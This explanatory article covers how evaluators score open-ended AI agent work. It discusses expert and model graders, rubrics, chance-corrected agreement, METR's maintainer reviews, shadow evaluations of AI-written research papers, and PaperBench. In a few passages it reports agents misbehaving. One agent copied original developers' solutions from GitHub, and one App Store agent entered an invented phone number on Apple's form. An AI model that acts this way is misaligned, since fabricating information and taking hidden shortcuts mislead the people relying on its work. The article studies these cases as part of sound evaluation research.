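# Scoring open-ended AI agent work that has no fixed success criterion

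## What changes when a task has no answer key

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can run code, use other software and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Evaluators measure an agent's capability by giving it tasks and grading the results. A program can grade some tasks, but others have no answer key, so a person or another AI model must judge the work.

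Bug fixes are easy to score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, gives an agent the code from before a repair and a description of the bug, and the agent writes a change to fix it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a program then applies the change and runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which must now pass, and tests that already passed, which must keep passing. Nobody has to read the code, and anyone who repeats the run should get the same result.

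Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked an agent to devise a way of detecting when the tables of data reaching a prediction model no longer resemble the model's training data, and to write up the result as a paper worthy of a leading machine-learning conference. No test can settle whether such a paper succeeds. Many different detectors might deserve publication, and so might a convincing demonstration that a promising approach fails. Someone has to judge whether the experiments support the conclusions, whether the result is new and whether it matters, and two qualified readers can disagree.

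### Open-ended tasks and verifiers

The bug fix has a *fixed success criterion*, a rule written before the work starts that determines pass or fail without further judgment. The test suite is an *automatic verifier*, a program that applies a fixed criterion or computes a metric, such as how fast some code runs. The research question is an *open-ended task*, which many different outputs could satisfy and which has no answer key or complete test. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen explains the difference by whether the right answers can be listed. A function that computes greatest common divisors must return 5 for 15 and 20. Nobody could list every good essay on a subject, so a grader can't check an essay against a list.

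A task is open-ended if it has no fixed success criterion, however easy or difficult it is. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. These problems are extremely hard, but they have a fixed criterion because a program can check any proposed solution. Summarising a long meeting on one page is open-ended, though it is easy by comparison.

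Most real work falls between the bug fix and the research paper. When the task is to make a program faster, its speed can be measured, but no particular speed marks the task as finished. In a report on a possible acquisition, a program can check the figures against the company's accounts, but not the judgment about which risks deserve attention. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction within research work: an exact match can settle what a firm's revenue was last quarter, but what counts as "comprehensive" depends on whether the reader wanted a market scan or a scientific report.

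Even for the bug fix, the tests define what the code must do but leave out much of what makes code worth keeping. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives documentation as an example in its *Research Update* (2025), since it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is clear. METR (2026) later found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. A fixed criterion can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking evaluation as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

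How evaluators run a task also affects where people place it on the scale. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but people commonly report results from a variant graded by an AI model. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the same task then works much more like an ordinary automated benchmark. The work is just as open-ended in both versions, but an automated grade makes it easy to forget that the grading involved judgment.

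### Why evaluators want open-ended tasks graded

People who track autonomy risk, the danger from AI systems that carry out long projects with little human oversight, pay particular attention to whether agents can do AI research. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that they soon will. Tasks with clean verifiers test only part of that ability. An agent that is improving a metric can measure each attempt and keep whatever scores better. As Kirgis and colleagues argue, this process does not cover choosing which hypotheses to pursue, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. It also gives the agent no practice at deciding when its work is good enough to stop, because the verifier's author has already decided that.

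Training makes the problem worse because developers now train models extensively by rewarding outputs that a program marks as correct, so any task that a program can grade can double as training material. METR (2026) concludes that it is hard to build automatically gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all, since they would essentially have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies train on. METR is similarly cautious about its own best-known measurement, which estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks behind that estimate as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, most of which involves other people and measures of success that no algorithm can compute.

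Benchmarks can also understate an agent's ability. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website blocks automated visitors. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues favour open-world evaluations, in which people closely study an agent's work on a few long real-world tasks.

How much this matters for AI research depends on how the leading companies make progress. If they do so mostly by improving well-defined metrics, verifier-scored tasks already capture a large part of what forecasters care about, but these tasks capture much less if progress depends more on picking the right question. Nobody has measured the proportions well, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know them.

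### What goes in and what comes out

The most direct method is expert judgment. An *expert grader* is a person with professional knowledge of the task. They read the agent's output, and perhaps its code and logs, and give a score, a verdict such as accept or reject, or a written review. A *model grader* is an AI model in the same role. It receives the task, the output and grading instructions, and some can also run the code and open the files.

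A *rubric* splits the judgment into a list or tree of separate questions about the output, whose answers combine into a grade. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for scientific research, gives an agent a published paper and a direction for a follow-up study. It then grades the agent's finished paper against a set of conditions based on a scientist's standard for that study.

In *pairwise comparison*, a judge sees two outputs for the same task and decides only which is better. Combining many of these choices produces a ranking of agents, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them did the job well.

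A *continuous improvement score* is the amount a metric changes between the start and end of the agent's work, with no pass mark. Epoch AI cites PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents further train small language models and are scored on how well those models then perform. A human result can serve as a reference point on such a task, but an agent that reaches it can keep raising its score. The method needs no judge, but it works only where somebody has found a metric worth improving.

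Evaluators can choose the grader (an expert or a model) separately from the grading method (a rubric or pairwise comparison). A professor or a language model can work through the same rubric, and either can pick the better of two reports. Evidence that a rubric works well when a professor uses it does not automatically apply when a model uses it.

Anthropic's guide summarises the trade-offs between three types of grader. Code-based checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern. Model graders can grade free-form output, though their verdicts can vary from run to run and need calibrating against human judgments. Human experts provide the standard for that calibration, but they are slow and expensive.

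### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. An evaluator can measure it by having one grader score the same output twice (test-retest reliability) or by having two graders score it without conferring. *Validity* is how well a grade reflects the quality it is supposed to measure.

A grader can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. For example, a program that grades research papers by counting their references will give the same paper the same grade every time, but the grade doesn't measure whether the experiments support the conclusion.

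A grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable without reading anything. Real graders can show milder forms of this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had AI models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order reversed. A grader that responds only to content should favour each position half the time. The most repeatable model they measured, a small one called Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, but its share of verdicts for the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from half. Several stronger models in the study showed almost no such bias, so the result is a warning about test-retest reliability more than about model graders in general.

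Random disagreement among graders and errors they share need different remedies. If graders disagree at random, averaging several gradings brings the score closer to what they would give on average. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the gradings share, and it may make a wrong score seem more reliable.

Reliability is much easier to measure than validity when a task has no answer key. An answer key lets an evaluator check validity by counting how often the grader is right. Without one, evaluators usually compare the grader with someone whose judgment they trust more, in most cases an expert, and any errors the expert makes carry over into the comparison.

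Some disagreement among experts is inherent in open-ended work, and evaluators have to measure it. In its guide, Anthropic advises using tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. That is sensible for a company testing its product, but evaluators who applied it strictly to research would throw out many of the tasks they most want to learn about. Anthropic acknowledges in the same guide that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

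### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, as it will be when agents attempt work that is mostly too hard for them.

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of papers, and suppose that they choose at random. They will both accept a given paper with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They agree 82% of the time without having read a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

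kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. If the two graders actually agree on 85% of papers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Counting out 1,000 papers shows why the figure is so low:

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
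|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Grader A rejects | 75 | 825 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The graders agree on 850 papers, nearly all of them rejections. Grader B accepts only 25 of the 100 papers that grader A accepts, so the 85% agreement rate is little help in identifying good papers.

Human peer review also looks less consistent after the same correction for chance. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those two figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Chance agreement would then be about 63%, so the observed agreement of about 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33.

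Kappa can be zero even when raters almost always agree. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check in which two people recorded whether the edit to each of 100 test items had changed the intended feature. One answered yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time. Kappa was still 0.00, because a rater who always answers yes would match the other rater on 98 items whatever the items contained. With almost no negative cases to find, the data could not show whether the raters could tell successful edits from failed ones, so the score is not evidence that they were careless. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare across task sets with very different acceptance rates, and readers need those rates too.

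The formula covers two graders who sort outputs into categories. For larger panels, or for scores on a scale, evaluators often use a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha. Both measure only agreement, so two graders who share a mistake can score highly on either. When one grader is a trusted expert, evaluators also can't tell from a low kappa whether the other is too lenient or too harsh. They need separate figures for the share of good work the other grader accepts (sensitivity) and the share of bad work it rejects (specificity).

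## Expert human judgment

An expert's verdict may be the closest thing to an answer key, but it depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the grading, so two studies that both report "expert review" may have measured quite different things.

### Arranging an expert review

Evaluators first choose who will grade the work. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), an agent compiled dossiers on ten scholars and summarised the impact of their research. The two staff members who run impact reporting at a research hub reviewed the drafts. They knew what a usable draft looked like because the drafts were meant for their own reports. An outside expert would have had less stake in the outcome, but might have applied a standard that nobody at the hub used.

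Graders' judgments also depend on what they are shown. Someone who reads only a finished research paper can judge its argument, but would need the code and logs to tell how many failed experiments the agent left out. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators have to examine an agent's whole run as well as its result, because an agent with access to tools can take shortcuts. Agents produce far more log text than people can read, so evaluators now have other agents search the logs, but those agents also make mistakes. In the summaries study, reviewers saw each finding with its source and the agent's reasoning. The designers left out details that would have added work without helping the reviewers judge, as well as the lists of publications, which the agent had copied directly from bibliographic databases.

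The choice of scale determines how much information a grade gives. An accept-or-reject decision matches how many workplaces judge work, but it doesn't show how close a rejected piece came to being accepted. A numerical scale can show this, though two experts may mean different things by a 3. The summaries study used the share of the agent's findings that both reviewers either accepted or edited. That suits a tool for writing first drafts, but it gives a finding that needed one word changed the same credit as one that needed heavy editing.

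Evaluators can also blind the graders by hiding information that might sway them. The two reviewers at the hub couldn't see each other's ratings, so neither could follow the other. Hiding whether a person or an agent did the work is harder, because AI-written work often has a recognisable style.

Finally, evaluators can ask the experts to grade human work alongside the agent's. Without this comparison, a low acceptance rate could mean that the agent did badly or that the graders are strict. The summaries study had no such comparison because nobody at the hub had been writing first drafts by hand. Its results can therefore show how much of the agent's output the staff could use, but not whether a person would have done better.

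### METR's reviews of working code

METR's two studies of agent-written code show how much these choices affect the result. For the August 2025 study, METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and METR ran the agent's code against the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The code passed 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points.

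METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions to judge whether each could go into the project without substantial extra work. They recorded each of five types of failure as present or absent. A submission counted as complete only if it had none of them, and all 15 had at least one.

| Type of failure | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
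| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Outside core functionality, which the tests check, submissions that passed the tests fell short about as often as those that failed them. Passing was therefore a poor indicator of whether the agent had done the rest of the job. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

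Reading the submissions also showed that in several runs the agent had found the original developer's solution on GitHub, the website that hosts both projects. The test results would not have shown this. METR excluded those runs.

Four passing submissions is a very small sample. If half of all test-passing submissions were acceptable, a random sample of four would still contain no acceptable ones about one time in sixteen. The graders were also METR's own researchers, who didn't maintain either project, and METR calls their time estimates very rough. METR also cautions that both projects are large and mature, with very high standards for documentation and testing, while much other software has looser ones. It adds that it chose tasks that came with many tests, and that such tasks may be more clearly specified than most. It also put little effort into improving the agent's performance, and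 more detailed instructions might have prevented some of the failures.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. SWE-bench Verified includes bugs from all three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written to fix 95 bugs. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It didn't tell them which changes came from an AI, and it asked them to accept or request changes much as they would in their normal work.

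On average, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their automated scores. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the code.

The 24-point figure includes a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. Perfectly consistent reviewers with unchanged standards would have accepted all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%. Without this correction, the average gap is about 35 points.

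Many of the disagreements over human-written changes seem to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, even though they rejected nearly a third of them.

The correction depends on how the maintainers treat bad changes. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's changes are good, and that maintainers accept good changes with probability 0.68 and bad ones with probability *f*. Their acceptance rate is then:

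acceptance rate = 0.68 × g + f × (1 − g)

Dividing by 0.68 recovers *g*, the share of a model's changes that are good, only if maintainers accept no bad changes (*f* = 0). If 40% of a model's changes are good and maintainers accept 10% of the bad ones, they accept 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 33.2% of its changes. Dividing that by 0.68 gives 49%, which is too high. The corrected scores could also be too low. The human-written changes were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily, which would make the baseline too high and lower the models' scores.

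The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 47 changes. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected score of a model with a 34% acceptance rate could be from 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

METR's study can't show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same change, because only scikit-learn had two reviewers and METR divided the changes between them at random. The gap between automated scores and acceptance was about 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, it is unclear whether its larger gap reflects a more demanding project or a stricter reviewer.

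METR concludes only that reading benchmark scores too literally is risky, not that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally rely on. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents a good deal, since all four passing submissions in the 2025 study had too few tests. To save effort, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automated tests. It checked this assumption on a small set of failing changes covering 27 bugs and found a valid change for only one of the bugs.

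The study provides much weaker evidence about progress over time. Acceptance rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't describe the agents of late 2026.

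### Shadow evaluations

Maintainers can compare a code change with the conventions of a project they know well, but a new research paper may have few readers who know its exact question that well. Kirgis and colleagues found such readers through *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The authors have spent months on the same problem, and the agent can't look up their findings.

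The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper, named after a model that makes predictions from tables, is about detecting harmful changes in data. The authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt.

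For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model credit. It also had its own virtual computer, access to the open web and separate credit for renting processors. It could request AI reviews of its drafts at any time. The finished papers were very hard to read, so the team asked the agents to rewrite them more accessibly.

The authors rejected both papers:

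| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The written reviews are more informative than the scores. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, found the choice of traits and experiments hard to justify and the prose so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. But both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and recognised the agents' initial hypotheses as close to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of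 hours of experiments on rented processors. They went wrong after their initial ideas failed, when they settled for narrower claims instead of starting again.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

#### What the AI reviewers concluded

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent, a separate AI reviewer that saw only the draft and a NeurIPS review form. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdicts. It raised many of the same objections as the authors, including the hand-picked traits in the Personas paper. However, it listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts.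 Both agents cited this verdict in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far more negative.

Both papers were bad, so the comparison offers some evidence about the AI reviewer's specificity and none about its sensitivity. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the AI reviewer was nearly as good a judge as the authors.

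#### A second model

To test whether the software around the model had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The time limit and the $3,000 budget stayed the same. This agent spent the money in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a dataset with real-world changes, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on changes it simulated. But the team judged that the agent's experiments were again too small to support much and that it had contributed nothing new.

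Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the paper's authors for this run. The finding that it failed in much the same way therefore rests on the team's own assessment and AI reviews, which are weaker evidence than the two graded papers.

#### How far to trust the verdicts

The study has substantial limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Two papers are a tiny sample of AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. He may well be right, but a reviewer who had never seen his paper couldn't have made that criticism.

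The graders were also coauthors of the study, and a member of its core team had coauthored the TabPFN paper. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team recruited collaborators with different views and published the authors' reviews. It withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished, so outside experts could regrade only the Personas paper.

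These biases could easily tip a borderline decision, but they explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 less convincingly. A non-expert could confirm some of the defects. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The Personas paper had no charts in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version. These defects are failures of presentation and instruction-following, so the claim that the agents lacked research judgment still depends on the graders and on the team's reading of the logs.

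The biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Nobody asked the authors to grade human papers on the same form, so it's unclear how many publishable papers they would also have rejected. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes they saw, and research reviewers are unlikely to be more consistent. If the agents had scored 3 out of 6, the result would have been almost impossible to interpret without a baseline.

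*Into the Unknown* notes that the authors in the shadow evaluations graded the attempts only after the papers existed. A grader who has not written down a standard beforehand can adjust it to fit the work, perhaps without noticing. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in the natural sciences, graded by experts who had not written the original papers. Those experts had no work of their own to defend, but the original papers were already public, so an agent might have found the answers.

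#### What has changed since August 2026

The team plans to use more papers and to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Two of the study's leaders say in an essay about it, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they intend to repeat shadow evaluations regularly. This would help because agents are improving quickly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, by the company's internal estimates, agents' success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures don't contradict the shadow evaluations, because an agent could improve on all of these tasks and still be poor at choosing and abandoning lines of research over six days. But they are a reason not to assume that the verdicts of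 summer 2026 still hold for newer models.

### Blind peer review

Sending an AI-written paper to a conference removes the graders' personal stake, since the reviewers have no competing answer to defend and needn't know that an AI wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues recount that Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold and was then withdrawn, as the parties had agreed in advance. A second developer, Intology, reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

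How much a paper's acceptance proves depends on how consistently reviewers judge papers. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees separately review some submissions. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Those figures imply that a rejected paper has a reasonable chance with another committee. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of papers, including half of the papers the other accepts. Then 12.5% of all papers are rejected by committee A but accepted by committee B. Since committee A rejects 75% of papers, a paper it rejects has a one in six chance (12.5/75) with committee B. This is an average, and the weakest papers will do worse. Even so, a developer who submitted six papers of the kind that a committee usually rejects could expect about one acceptance.

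AI-written papers cost little to produce, so developers can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Readers would then learn almost nothing about how often the system does good work. Sakana's result is more informative because the company reported that it submitted three papers and one scored high enough for acceptance. Even a full count of submissions omits any papers that the developers discarded beforehand.

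Blind reviewers may also know less about the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences have grown so fast that they rely on software to match papers with reviewers, who are often inexperienced or work in another area. Even a well-matched reviewer may have only a few hours, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. Reviewers could easily miss a mistake that someone who worked on the original study would spot at once. Conference acceptance is still useful evidence that a paper can meet the standard human researchers face, provided the developer reports every submission.

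### Open-world evaluations

Shadow evaluations are one example of the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues favour. Evaluators look closely at a few long tasks in a real setting, and they may let people help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. A study can qualify as open-world without having all of these features.

The same group runs a project called CRUX to carry out such evaluations regularly. In the first, the team asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team was more interested in how the agent handled the bureaucracy, such as certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review, than in the programming. After two dry runs, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

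The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. People stepped in five times. The team attributed four interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

This evaluation had a fixed success criterion, publication, which Apple's reviewers decided. The criterion proved undemanding, since they approved an app with a sound switch that did nothing and a promotional screenshot with visible formatting errors. The logs also showed that the agent had entered an invented phone number on Apple's form, although it had asked the team for help with other missing information. An evaluator who recorded only the approval would have missed this, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

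#### The dispute over small studies

Critics can reasonably object that a study like this is hard to repeat and leaves too much to the discretion of the people running it, and Kapoor and colleagues largely agree. Results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so one run of each agent isn't enough to rank them. Two groups that set nominally the same task may not get comparable results. An agent that attempts the task a year later may find a solution online that wasn't there before. The team also had to decide which interventions to blame on the agent, and it describes its treatment of the software crash as a judgment call.

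They defend these studies as answering a different question from benchmarks. Estimating how often an agent succeeds takes many attempts, but a single success can show that something has become possible. Large benchmarks would be too expensive to run at $1,000 for each of several hundred tasks, let alone at the roughly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. An early demonstration also gives institutions time to prepare. The team told Apple about its result four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions.

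This defence works well for the app study but less well for the shadow evaluations. One published app is enough to prove that an agent can publish an app, but two rejected papers can't prove that agents are unable to do good research, because a different question, a stronger model or better software might have produced a better paper. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol makes the software explanation less likely, but it covered only one of the two questions. Even a success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

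Publishing the logs partly answers the objection about discretion. Nobody can reproduce the run exactly, but outsiders can check whether the evidence supports the team's account of it. This takes considerable effort. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs of the shadow evaluations, and its members still disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

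Kapoor and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what ability a study is meant to measure. The reaction to Anthropic's C compiler shows why. Enthusiasts compared it with what earlier agents could do and saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with a competent compiler engineer's work and found it lacking. More graders or better blinding would not have settled the argument, because the two sides were answering different questions.

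## Rubrics: dividing a judgment into separate questions

A rubric sets the standard before the graders see the work. An expert states what the work must achieve. The evaluators split that statement into narrower requirements, and keep splitting until each one is a question small enough for graders to answer with little disagreement. These questions are the rubric's *leaves*.

Choosing the leaves and the formula that combines their answers takes judgment too, and either choice can change the result a great deal.

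### Building the tree

The benchmark *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) popularised rubrics for AI research. It tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, by writing all the code themselves. Replication is less open-ended than original research because the paper states the results to aim for. But a finished attempt is a large collection of code and output that could take many forms, so no single test can grade it.

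Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. The team kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could judge each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, each graded pass or fail.

Some leaves test whether the agent wrote correct code for a step, some whether that code ran, and the rest whether the output matches the paper's findings. One result leaf, for example, tests whether removing a particular component from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup. Replication means matching the results, so the team could have used only result leaves, but it added the others to give partial credit. The agent doesn't see the rubric and has to work out from the paper what matters. Before grading, the evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces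 from numbers the agent typed in.

The rubric's writers also give each branch a weight for its importance relative to its neighbours, however difficult it is. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf 0. Every branch above the leaves gets the weighted mean of the scores below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

The same calculation repeats up the tree until it produces one grade. In this invented example, the leaves within each branch have equal weight:

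| Branch | Weight | Leaves passed | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written correctly | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Experiments run | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Results match the paper | 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The grade is (1 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25) / 4 = 50%. Counting leaves would give 11 out of 16, or 69%, because the easiest branch has the most leaves. In PaperBench's rubric for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are about whether something ran and only 22 are about whether the results match. If every leaf counted equally, the results would make up about 1% of the grade.

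Weights solve that problem, but choosing them requires another judgment. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. The choice of rubric can change scores considerably. On a cheaper variant of their benchmark that keeps only the leaves about code, OpenAI's o1 scored 43%, compared with 24% on the full version. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.48), so the variant is a poor guide to which papers the agent replicated well.

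Rubrics of this kind take a lot of work to write and apply. Each took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and the team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the team used a model grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 an attempt. On leaves that people had also graded, the model's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader passes bad work or fails good work.

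### Whether splitting makes grades more accurate

A rubric shows where a grade came from, but the grade may be no more accurate than an overall judgment. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having language models grade written answers that experts had already scored. The answers included argumentative essays, responses to biology questions and responses to harmful requests. Giving the model one rubric for the whole answer worked best, and its average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders' error. Breaking the criteria into a tree consistently did worse than simpler methods.

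This result probably doesn't fully apply to agents' research. A model can read an essay all at once, but a PaperBench attempt was often too long for the grader, which had to pick the ten most relevant files for each leaf. Splitting the judgment was partly a way to make the material manageable. Starace and colleagues expect rubrics to need fewer divisions as graders improve. Still, a rubric with more leaves isn't necessarily more accurate, and evaluators can test whether it is by having the same model grade the same work with more leaves and with fewer.

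### Research questions nobody has answered

*Into the Unknown* extends the method to work with no published result to match. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published on any of these directions. One study would test how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another would test whether and where a particular theory of laser and plasma behaviour breaks down under certain conditions.

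The team asked each scientist for a research direction and the criteria a successful study must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned the answers into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then edited line by line. One rubric covers the research itself, and the other covers integrity, such as whether every number in the paper traces back to a recorded experiment.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. For six of the directions, they also had eight high-end graphics processors. Because agents often stopped before finishing, the team relaunched each one up to five times to review and continue its work.

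A valid submission had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** it passes every item on the integrity rubric.
- **Completeness:** it includes all the required material, such as a plan dated before the experiments and a record of failed attempts.
- **Sufficiency:** it meets all the success conditions that the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent that could inspect the files, graded every submission four times. An item passed only if it received the highest available rating at least three times. The team applied each condition both strictly, requiring every item to pass, and more leniently, requiring 90% to pass. No submission met all three conditions under strict grading.

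| Model | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Integrity: strict / 90% | Completeness: strict / 90% | Sufficiency: strict / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
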